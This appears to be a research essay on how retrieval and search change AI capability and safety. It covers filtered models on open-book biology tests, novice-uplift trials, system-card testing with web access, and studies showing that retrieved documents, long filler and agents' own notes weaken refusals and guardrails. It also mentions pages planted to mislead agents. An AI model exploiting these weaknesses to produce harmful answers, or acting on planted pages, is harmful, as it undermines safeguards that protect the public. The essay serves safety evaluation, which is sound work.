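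It is hard to show that a model lacks knowledge, because a model that knows very little can still do fairly well on a multiple-choice test. On the public test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject did not restore the missing knowledge to the level of the ordinary model. These filtered models come about as close as any so far to meeting the first premise of the inability argument.

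The researchers then tested what happens when the context supplies the missing knowledge. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert should be able to answer from memory, a non-expert should find the question hard, and anyone who has read the abstract should find it trivial. Each model took the test both closed-book and open-book, with the abstract provided only in the open-book version.

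The filtered and ordinary models both did well on the open-book test. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still understand them in the text provided.

This was the easiest form of retrieval, because the right abstract was always in the context and each question needed only one fact from it. The result does not show that a filtered model could plan a project from dozens of papers, where a lack of background knowledge would probably matter more. But these models were small, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size, so a larger filtered model would probably make better use of what it read.

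O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, further training that preserves a model's internal processing of harmless text and scrambles its processing of harmful text. It can therefore work even when the harmful information is in the context. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book questions, although the context contained the answers. This supports the premise missing from the inability argument, that the model could not use the knowledge if the context supplied it. No defence in the study held against every combination of attacks, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend several layers of protection.

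Reducing the amount of text on a subject may achieve much less than removing it. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction. The two models did about equally well on both general and biology tests. A developer's statement that it has filtered the training data is therefore weak support for the first premise without a closed-book test of the finished model.

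### Could a person simply search?

O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to worrying about the open-book result. If a model can find dangerous text with a search tool, a person can use the same tool without the model. The important measure for safety is uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use. A model that only fetches a page anyone could have found provides almost no uplift.

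This argument is convincing when the danger lies in a single fact on a page that is easy to find. It is less convincing when a novice would not know which terms to search for, could not tell a good source from a bad one, or would have to combine several sources written for specialists.

The objection also counts against filtering. If a novice could easily find and use the text, a model that had memorized it would not add much either, so removing it from the weights would achieve little. Filtering and retrieval both matter most for knowledge that is public but hard for a novice to find or apply.

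Two studies from February 2026 tested whether models help with such knowledge. Both gave one group of novices web access and another group web access plus AI models.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the web without AI and 77 to use the web with the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block some biology answers. Participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together model an advanced virology procedure. The tasks included measuring small volumes accurately and keeping cells alive.

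The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it is weak evidence in either direction. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the web group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the success rate they saw in the web group, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds of success about two times in three.

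Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the web group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates could be due to chance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the model group. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

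Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on a task that required choosing materials from a long list, they often recommended the wrong ones, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

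### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work that people can do at a computer. They used eight sets of biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to problems that took up to 13 hours. People with access to models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times as high, although the paper uses the odds figure to describe people with models as 4.16 times "more accurate".

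On a test of practical virology questions, novices with models scored 27.7% and novices with only the web scored 5.1%. Experts with the web but no AI scored 22.2%. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so people were not yet getting the most out of the models.

Only part of the study was randomised. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds, most of whom did a single coding task. The other ten alternated between working with and without models, and did all the multiple-choice and written tasks. Some participants came across questions from two of the public benchmarks online, so search-time contamination can affect people as well as agents. The researchers stopped using one of those benchmarks early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other.

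For a long virology design problem, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the underlying method. Models made no clear difference on this problem. People with models scored 53.4%, and people without them scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper meant participants had to read the right material rather than search for it. If they are right, much of the models' value on other tasks may have come from helping novices find the right material.

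That explanation fits the result but has little other support. The result comes from one of eight sets of tasks, the instructions to participants accidentally left out a required part, and the models sometimes refused to help. The models also did not receive the paper, so participants who relied on them may have been working from worse sources than those who read it.

The two studies can both be right. Answering a hard question at a computer depends mostly on knowledge and reasoning, which a model can supply, whereas laboratory work also takes manual skill and trained observation. The objection about ordinary search holds fairly well for the laboratory work, because the web seems to have given novices most of what the models of mid-2025 could offer. It fails for the computer tasks, because people with models answered far more questions correctly even though everyone could search the same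 web.

Neither study shows how much of the uplift came from retrieval, because neither compared a model with search to the same model without it. Neither used a filtered model, either. A trial could isolate the effect by giving every participant web access and assigning each to one of four conditions: no AI, a filtered model without search, the same filtered model with search, or an ordinary model with search. If people using the filtered model with search did as well as those using the ordinary model, filtering would have achieved little in practice.

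### Which tests allow search

In February 2025, OpenAI released a deep-research agent whose main purpose was browsing. The company tested the agent for dangerous capabilities in several settings, including with and without browsing. It also tested a research version without the extra safety training, since refusals can hide what a model can do. OpenAI rated the agent a medium risk in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, an ability that would have raised the rating to high.

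Browsing made some of the scores harder to interpret. In many cybersecurity tests, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and find a secret piece of text. Hobbyists publish solutions to these exercises, so an agent can look up the secret without breaking into anything. OpenAI included these tainted attempts in its most generous estimate, and the agent still fell short of the high-risk level. This method is sound for ruling out a danger, since the true score must be lower than the inflated one. It could not have shown that the agent was dangerous if the inflated score had exceeded the high-risk level.

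In a safety test, however, an answer on the web is sometimes part of the danger. A published laboratory method works for anyone who reads it, whereas the secret from a practice exercise opens only one practice system. If testers block the page that describes the method so that the model can't look it up, they learn what the model can do without that page, but not what a customer could do with the model and a browser.

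#### Worst-case tests of open weights

Wallace and colleagues estimated what a skilled attacker could do with the released weights of gpt-oss. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and gave it a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its high-risk level.

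Wallace and colleagues also wanted to know how much the release would add to what open models could already do. On four outside tests, the specially trained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. The researchers did not give the rival models the same special training or tools, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. The true gap was therefore probably smaller, which strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk. Open models in general, with good search tools, may also have been more capable than the study's figures for the rivals suggest.

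#### Two system cards from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, lists seven biology tests for a family of three models. Four test for the company's "high" level, which means meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat. Three test for "critical", which covers helping an expert develop a new one. Only two of the seven descriptions mention the web:

| Test | Level | Web access mentioned | Best new model | Threshold |
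|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | No | 55.5% | 31% |
| Mistakes in published lab protocols | High | No | 43.5% | 54% |
| Hands-on know-how, multiple-choice | High | No | 84.1% | 80% |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab protocols | High | No | 48.0% | 36.4% |
| Predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy vector assemble | Critical | Web search | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| Predicting which proteins bind to a target | Critical | Browser | Below threshold | 30% |
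| Designing DNA sequences | Critical | No | Below threshold | 90% |

(The 84.1% counts refusals as correct answers, so that a cautious model does not look incapable. The vector score is a correlation between predicted and measured values, and the DNA threshold is a win rate against an existing design program.)

Lack of web access matters most when a model falls below a threshold. The models passed three of the four "high" tests, and search could only have confirmed those results. They failed the fourth, on published protocols, where search seems most likely to help because the original protocols are online. That failure did not affect OpenAI's decision, since it treated all three models as high-capability anyway. OpenAI used the "critical" tests to rule out a danger, and for that purpose the two that allow web access are stronger evidence than the one with no mention of it.

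The company also warns that its results are a lower bound, because longer runs or different software around the model could reveal more capability. It treated the models as high-capability as a precaution, and says further laboratory trials with novices could change its view.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the next flagship, shows how quickly a tested model can become a different product. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September, it also corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had set up the original runs wrongly.

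#### An outside tester

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the content filter for biology switched off. SecureBio lists no tools for its four question-and-answer tests. In one group of agent tasks, the models could run code and use specialist software, and in a second group they could also search the web.

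Search was therefore available in the tests that most resemble real work, but the model refused so many of those tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from them. The clearest results came from the questions, for which no search tool is listed. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test, where novices using mid-2025 models had scored 27.7%, so the trials with novices already reflect much weaker technology.

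The comparison with human experts is also uneven. The experts in the baselines that Zhang et al. describe had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except AI models and colleagues. If the model answered without search, it beat people who could use the web, and the comparison probably understates what the model could do with the same access.

### When tools or sources change after the test

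An open-book result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, whereas a closed-book result stays true as long as the weights do not change.

| Change after the test | Effect on the old result | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds search to a model tested without it | It still describes the weights but not the product | Repeat the tests with search switched on |
| The developer turns the model into a long-running agent | Short runs may understate what it can do | Test long runs with the agent's real tools |
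| A search service adds a specialist collection | The system can find text that was out of reach before | Rerun a fixed set of questions regularly and compare the pages found |
| A customer connects a private datastore | The developer may never see the documents | Before release, test the model with relevant text already in its context |
| Someone posts the test's answers online | The score rises without any new danger | Replace the leaked questions |
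| A publisher blocks the search tool | The score falls, perhaps only for a while | Keep the safeguards, since access may return |

Placing the text directly in the context, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is the most useful of these tests for a developer that can't predict which sources people will connect. It shows what the model could do if retrieval worked perfectly. If the model fails even then, a better search engine or a new datastore is unlikely to make that task possible. If it succeeds, the developer knows that its safety case depends on keeping the text out of reach or on some other safeguard. Each test covers only the task and documents in it, so it can't rule out help from untested combinations of sources.

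Trials with people are too slow to repeat after every change. During the eight-week laboratory trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and participants then received these models. It is more practical to test each new tool automatically and run a new trial when the tests show a large jump in capability. Developers can also set their thresholds with a margin for later improvements.

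Developers of open-weight models have to do this work before release, because they cannot withdraw the copies or see which tools people attach to them. Testing gpt-oss with a browser was therefore reasonable even if some customers would run it without one, since adding a browser takes far less skill and money than training a model.

### Databases for trusted users

If the danger comes partly from the sources, developers can control access to them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use knowledge out of a model's training text and keep it in a separate database. A vetted vaccine researcher could use the model with the database, and everyone else would use the model without it. The researcher would lose little, since the filtered models could use such information when given it.

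This has practical advantages over leaving the knowledge in the weights and training the model to refuse. The company could record every lookup and withdraw a user's access immediately. If an untrusted user got past the model's refusals, the model would have less to reveal.

The plan works only for text that is hard to get elsewhere. If the same papers are on the open web, an untrusted user can find them with a browser, and the model can find them if it has a general search tool. The company would need to restrict that tool on the same subjects, or add a safeguard such as circuit breaking for untrusted users. It would also have to keep the documents out of notes and saved pages that the system might reuse for someone else. The plan does not work for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can attach any datastore.

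The company also has to decide how strictly to check people before giving them access. A strict check would shut out students, small laboratories and researchers in countries where the company can't verify them, but relaxing it would let in some of the people the database is meant to exclude.

OpenAI already gives trusted users access to more capabilities by varying the safeguards from user to user. With GPT-5.6, it reserves the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for "trusted defenders", and security professionals can apply for models with fewer safeguards. If OpenAI used a separate database instead, it would vary what the system can read. Each new document would change what the trusted version can do, so the company would have to test that version again as the collection grew.

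## Whether retrieval makes a model behave less safely

A system's disposition, meaning what it tends to do, can differ from its capability, meaning what it is able to do. For example, a chatbot that could write a persuasive speech denying climate change may refuse to write one. Developers create this tendency to refuse mainly by training the model further on harmful requests and suitable replies.

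Retrieval can change what a model is able to do and, separately, what it tends to do. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology abstracts, which supplied knowledge the models lacked. A document with nothing harmful in it might also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests with knowledge it already has. A safety test without retrieval would miss this, because the model would refuse every time.

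Refusals might not carry over to a model with retrieval because its prompts look different from those used in safety training. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) point out in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that developers design safety training mainly for models without retrieval. The harmful training requests are often only a sentence or two long. A retrieval system gives the model an instruction to answer from some documents, then several paragraphs of text, then the question. Most training examples that looked like this were probably harmless tasks, such as summarising an article, where the right response was to comply.

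### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once from its weights alone and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question. In the main retrieval version, the researchers instructed the models to use only those paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

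| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval | Unsafe answers with retrieval | Unsafe answers when the documents were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% |
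| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% |

(The rates with retrieval are averages of the rates for safe and unsafe documents, weighted by how often each kind came up.)

Eight of the eleven models became clearly less safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little, and Zephyr, a model with its safety training removed, was already unsafe.

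Harmful text from Wikipedia accounts for only a small part of the increase. Two models checked the documents, and both classified at least one of the five paragraphs as unsafe for only 5.3% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, Llama 3 8B would give about 3 unsafe answers without retrieval and 92 with it. About 75 of those 92 would come from questions with safe documents.

Differences between the questions can't explain why Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers more often with safe documents than without retrieval, even though the questions that retrieved unsafe documents were mostly about malware. Questions that retrieved safe documents made up 94.7% of the total, so even if all of the model's unsafe answers without retrieval had been to those questions, its unsafe rate on them would have been only 0.32%. With the safe documents, the rate was 7.9%.

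Some of the extra answers counted as unsafe are less alarming than that label suggests, because the 16 categories of harm include tailored financial advice and practising law without authorisation as well as malware. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system built to search legal statutes might reasonably answer some of those questions. But Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in 7 categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it, so the problem was not limited to borderline subjects.

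### Three possible causes

An and colleagues tested whether the cause lay in the model's own safety, in the documents, or in how well the model used documents.

Models that were safer without retrieval were usually safer with it too. Many of the questions that led to unsafe answers without documents also led to unsafe answers when documents were provided.

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers more likely, but the model could also give unsafe answers when the documents were safe. Sometimes it put harmless information to a harmful use. In one case, it used a document about why people deny climate change, and how to respond to them, to write a speech denying climate change. In other cases, it added harmful details from its own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that relevant documents make a question look like an ordinary research task, and that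 once the model starts to answer, it draws on everything it learned in training.

To test how well the models used documents, the researchers gave them 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while the others answered 64% to 78% correctly and refused less than 5%. Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers may therefore be due more to poor use of the documents than to good judgement.

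The results also cast doubt on reusing safety tests, because a model's weaknesses may differ with and without retrieval. Prompts that researchers had optimised to defeat a model's refusals without retrieval mostly failed once documents were present.

### From Wikipedia to the open web

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*) compared models without retrieval, with access to Wikipedia, and with access to the open web. The models were GPT-4o mini and four open models with three to seven billion parameters. The agents could decide whether to search. Two sets of questions tested for social bias, and two tested responses to harmful requests. A judging model scored each answer from 1 to 5, with higher scores for less biased or safer answers.

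| Test | Refusals: no retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Score: no retrieval | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 90.4% | 69.8% | 63.7% | 4.38 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| AIR-Bench (bias) | 75.2% | 53.2% | 51.1% | 3.85 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| XSTest (harm) | 96.6% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 4.91 | 4.53 | 4.60 |
| SafeArena (harm) | 84.2% | 63.0% | 60.4% | 4.54 | 3.96 | 3.81 |

(These are averages over the five models. The web figures also average two web agents.)

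Yu and colleagues describe safety as falling steadily as access widens. In these averages, most of the fall occurs when agents gain access to Wikipedia, and moving to the open web adds little. On the bias tests, some agents refused less often than versions of the same models whose refusals had been deliberately disabled, but on the harm tests those versions generally refused least.

The bias results are harder to interpret than the harm results. The researchers shortened the BBQ questions to make them searchable, which produced questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A search can answer this with employment statistics, and a model that reports them has not necessarily become more prejudiced. Answers that avoid or discuss stereotypes score higher, so a brief factual answer could lose points.

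A single Wikipedia document caused most of the drop in Llama 3.2's safety, and fetching more had only a small further effect. Yu and colleagues then improved the agent's queries, which raised the share of needed documents among its top five results from 17% to 50% on a separate test. Safety scores often improved slightly but stayed below those of the plain model.

Instructions to consider ethics before searching and to check the answer afterwards helped more. On SafeArena, they raised the average refusal rate from 63.0% to 72.4% for the Wikipedia agents and from 60.4% to 72.8% for the web agents, which reversed roughly half of the drop from the 84.2% rate without retrieval. The paper describes such prompts as failing, which is too strong for these figures.

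Retrieved documents can also weaken the separate filters that many developers place around a model. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a single retrieved document changed the filters' verdicts, and the filters usually missed more of the harmful content when documents were present. Adding more documents made little difference.

### Longer text or related text?

Adding documents lengthens the input, changes the instructions, and adds text about the subject of the harmful request. Unrelated documents are a useful control because they keep the length and instructions the same while removing the subject. An and colleagues used unrelated documents to test accuracy but not safety.

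Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran this control on five open models. They wrote harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia and tested 346 of them with no documents, with documents containing the answer, with related documents that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents. They supplied the documents directly, so a poor retriever could not make a model look safe. They also gave the models harmless questions from another benchmark, including a version with the answer supplied. The table shows how often each model answered correctly:

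| Model | Harmless, answer supplied | Harmful, answer supplied | Harmful, related documents | Harmful, unrelated documents | Harmful, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 91.9% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84.4% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

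Comparing the first two columns helps separate capability from disposition. All five models could find answers to harmless questions in the documents. Phi-4 and Llama answered harmful questions less than half as often as harmless ones, which suggests that their refusals still had some effect. Ministral and Qwen answered both kinds about equally often. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so the gap in answer rates is only a rough measure of disposition.

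A correct answer to a harmful question is not always harmful, so three safety filters also judged the responses. Agreement between the filters was only moderate to substantial, but they showed similar overall trends. For every model, harmful answers were most common when the documents contained the answer and least common when the documents were unrelated. When the documents were related but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers at about their usual rate or less often, Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and only Qwen became much less safe. Qwen refused one question without documents, but when given related documents, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied one from its own knowledge.

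Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a more general effect, that models comply more with harmful requests when given related text. They tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests and scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 with no page, 1.72 with an unrelated page and 2.66 with a related one. Even related pages that opposed the harmful act, including safety warnings, raised the average to 2.25. The harmful details in the answers were often absent from those pages, so the pages had probably made the models more willing to share what they already knew.

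The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, which also contains the exception in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the four Qwen models' average score by 0.70 points, but the other four models' average by only 0.20.

Both studies suggest that a few unrelated pages do not make models less safe, but a model told to answer from documents about gardening may decline a harmful question only because the documents don't cover it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that such refusals became more common as the documents became less relevant. The model's disposition to refuse harmful questions might therefore have weakened without producing any harmful answers. A better control would keep the instructions and length the same in every condition and always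 let the model use its own knowledge. Length or format would be a cause if unrelated text raised the rate of harmful answers, and subject matter would be if only related text raised it.

Very long contexts can affect refusals even when the added text is irrelevant. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful tasks for agents. With random text, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to a much lower level. GPT-5's rate was high and did not fall. The first two models also got much worse at harmless tasks, so some of the change may reflect a general loss of ability rather than a change in how they handle harmful requests. These results are weak evidence about the effect of adding five Wikipedia paragraphs, which are far shorter.

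An agent's own notes can have a similar effect to related documents. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that became less safe after retrieving records of harmless past tasks. The records mostly describe how to complete tasks, which can lead an agent to act when it should stop. For example, a procedure for lighting something may be harmless in one household task and dangerous in another.

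### Where the effect is small or reversed

Retrieval can make answers more truthful while making refusals less reliable. Yu and colleagues found that with retrieval, Llama 3.2's average factual accuracy score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5 on questions about Wikipedia, and from 3.30 to as much as 3.68 on web questions. They also found no significant change in the model's safety score on 250 harmless prompts. For a system that mainly answers ordinary factual questions, fewer false statements may matter more than fewer refusals of harmful questions.

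Retrieval also seems to reduce refusals less in larger models. On SafeArena, access to Wikipedia cut the refusal rate from 82% to 24% for the Gemma 3 model with one billion weights, and from 91% to 70% for the version with 27 billion.

The effect was much smaller in several commercial models. According to Nawal and colleagues, pages opposing the harmful act raised the average score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models. These models predate the flagships of late 2026, so the results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 behaves. Outside researchers may find it hard to test the newer models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of use. Developers could run the same test internally.

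### Training refusals with search switched on

If the problem is that safety training does not cover retrieval, developers can include retrieval in the training. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tried this with search agents based on Qwen 2.5. They first measured the share of harmful answers on one set of harmful requests:

| System | 7 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
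|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Documents added automatically | 44.3% | 21.7% |
| Agent that chooses when to search | 29.1% | 11.8% |

The larger agent was only slightly less safe than the model alone, perhaps because it could choose not to search. Training the smaller agent solely to answer factual questions raised its rate from 29.1% to 32.4%. This training rewarded correct answers and gave the agent no incentive to refuse.

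Zhan and colleagues then mixed harmful requests into the training. They rewarded safe and helpful answers, gave a smaller reward for safe search queries, and penalized unsafe ones. The rate of harmful answers fell to 2.2%, while accuracy on factual questions stayed about the same. For the agent trained only on factual questions, removing unsafe documents from the search results lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 32.4% to 31.7%. That fits the evidence that harmful answers often come from the model's own knowledge.

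The method worked less well on a model with three billion parameters. After training, the smaller model still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of a set of requests written to get around refusals, compared with 1.9% for the larger model. The experiments also used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so they do not show how well the training would work on the open web.

### Pages written to mislead

On the open web, a page's author may also have written it to mislead an AI system or give it instructions. System cards often report tests in which developers plant such material in simulated tasks and count how often the system acts on it. The count depends on the search setup as well as the model. In *SafeSearch* (2025), a separate benchmark with the same name, unreliable search results misled GPT-4.1 mini in 90.5% of cases in a simple search system, but in 57.4% when it worked as a deep-research agent that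 could compare sources.

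## Forecasting capability when tools and sources change

Forecasters often predict what AI systems will be able to do from the amount of compute that developers will use to train them. Retrieval could make such forecasts too low:

1. Training compute predicts capability.
2. Retrieval adds capability for very little training compute.
3. So a forecast based on training compute understates what systems will be able to do.

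Both premises were easier to defend in 2023 than they are now, and the conclusion holds only for some kinds of forecast.

### How well training compute predicts capability

Training compute is a good guide to capability over several years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, and the models have become far more capable.

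Compute is a much weaker guide to the difference between two recent models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, less than a seventh as much. The two models came out a month apart in 2025, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher (150 against 147) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, which scored 137. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training and used a smaller model.

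The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. A forecast that assumed a fixed relation between compute and capability would have been too low after April 2024, though retrieval was probably not the main reason.

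### How cheap retrieval is

The retrieval methods in the 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues added at most 3.3% to a model's training compute, but the increase is less clear for current search agents. In its 2025 launch announcement, *Grok 4*, xAI describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" and says it also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to search and run code. To estimate Grok 4's training compute, Epoch assumed that reinforcement learning used 10% to 100% as much compute as the initial training.

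xAI has not published the share that went into learning to search. Whatever the share was, it is already part of Grok 4's training compute, so a forecaster who uses the full total has already counted the cost of that skill.

### Level and slope

Suppose that training compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, and that retrieval has the same effect as multiplying it by m. After t years, the effective compute is

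m · C₀ · gᵗ

and its logarithm is

log m + log C₀ + t · log g

If m is constant, retrieval adds the same amount, log m, in every year, so the trend line moves up but keeps its slope. A forecaster who fitted the line to closed-book scores would underestimate open-book scores, but the error would not grow when measured in compute. A forecaster who fitted it to open-book scores has already included retrieval and would count it twice by adding log m.

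If m shrinks as models grow, the lines with and without retrieval move closer together. For example, if m is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is training compute, the slope with retrieval is (1 − γ) · log g, which is lower than the slope without it.

The forecast falls further behind every year only if m keeps growing. Suppose better search tools raised m from 2 to 8 over three years, or by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Fivefold growth in compute each year would then have the effect of eightfold growth. Once the tools stopped improving, effective growth would return to fivefold a year, and anyone who had extrapolated the faster rate would overestimate capability.

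*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a similar error. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the previous design that grows with model size. Someone who measures that advantage each year on ever larger models will find continuing progress even if nobody has improved the design. The essay also lists tools among the changes that matter but can't really be expressed as efficiency gains.

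### Converting a gain into months

A multiplier can be converted into the time that compute would take to grow by the same factor:

months = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, retrieval from the training data was worth an average factor of 4.86 on MMLU, and 2.88 for the largest model. If compute grows fourfold a year, the average gain equals 12 × 1.58 / 1.39 = 13.7 months of growth. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates:

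| Annual growth in training compute | 4.86-fold gain | 2.88-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 14.8 months | 9.9 months |
| 4 times | 13.7 months | 9.2 months |
| 5 times | 11.8 months | 7.9 months |
| 6 times | 10.6 months | 7.1 months |

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows by a factor of five a year, with a 90% range of four to six. It found that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth could fall to a factor of 3.6 a year (5 divided by 1.4), although developers could make up the difference by using more chips. Retrieval is worth more months in the top row only because compute grows more slowly there.

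These months measure growth in compute alone, but AI progress also comes from better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. With compute itself growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, and the two gains shrink to about seven and five months. The essay disputes the estimate and puts improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, at roughly 30% a year, which would make the gains worth about ten and seven months.

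All these figures apply to MMLU. For grade-school arithmetic, where retrieval barely helps, the answer would be close to zero months.

### From small models to the frontier

The largest model in the experiments by Fang and colleagues took 7.34 × 10²³ operations to train. Grok 4 took about 680 times as much, and results from the five models tested don't show how the multiplier changes over that range. If it kept falling at the average rate between the smallest and largest models, it would be about 1.3 for a model of Grok 4's size, equivalent to less than two months of fivefold annual growth. If it levelled off at about four, as it does when both compute figures come from the fitted curve, it would be equivalent to ten months.

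Retrieval could add less to a frontier model than to a smaller one, because the frontier model has seen more text and may have memorised much of what a datastore could offer. But a frontier model can also write better queries, search repeatedly and understand harder documents, so it could gain more. Davidson and colleagues noted that many techniques begin to work only once a model is large enough, and they left open how the gains change with scale.

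MMLU is also a poor test for the largest models, because their scores are already close to the maximum. Measuring how much they gain from search requires testing the same model on harder questions, with and without search.

### Grok 4 and Humanity's Last Exam

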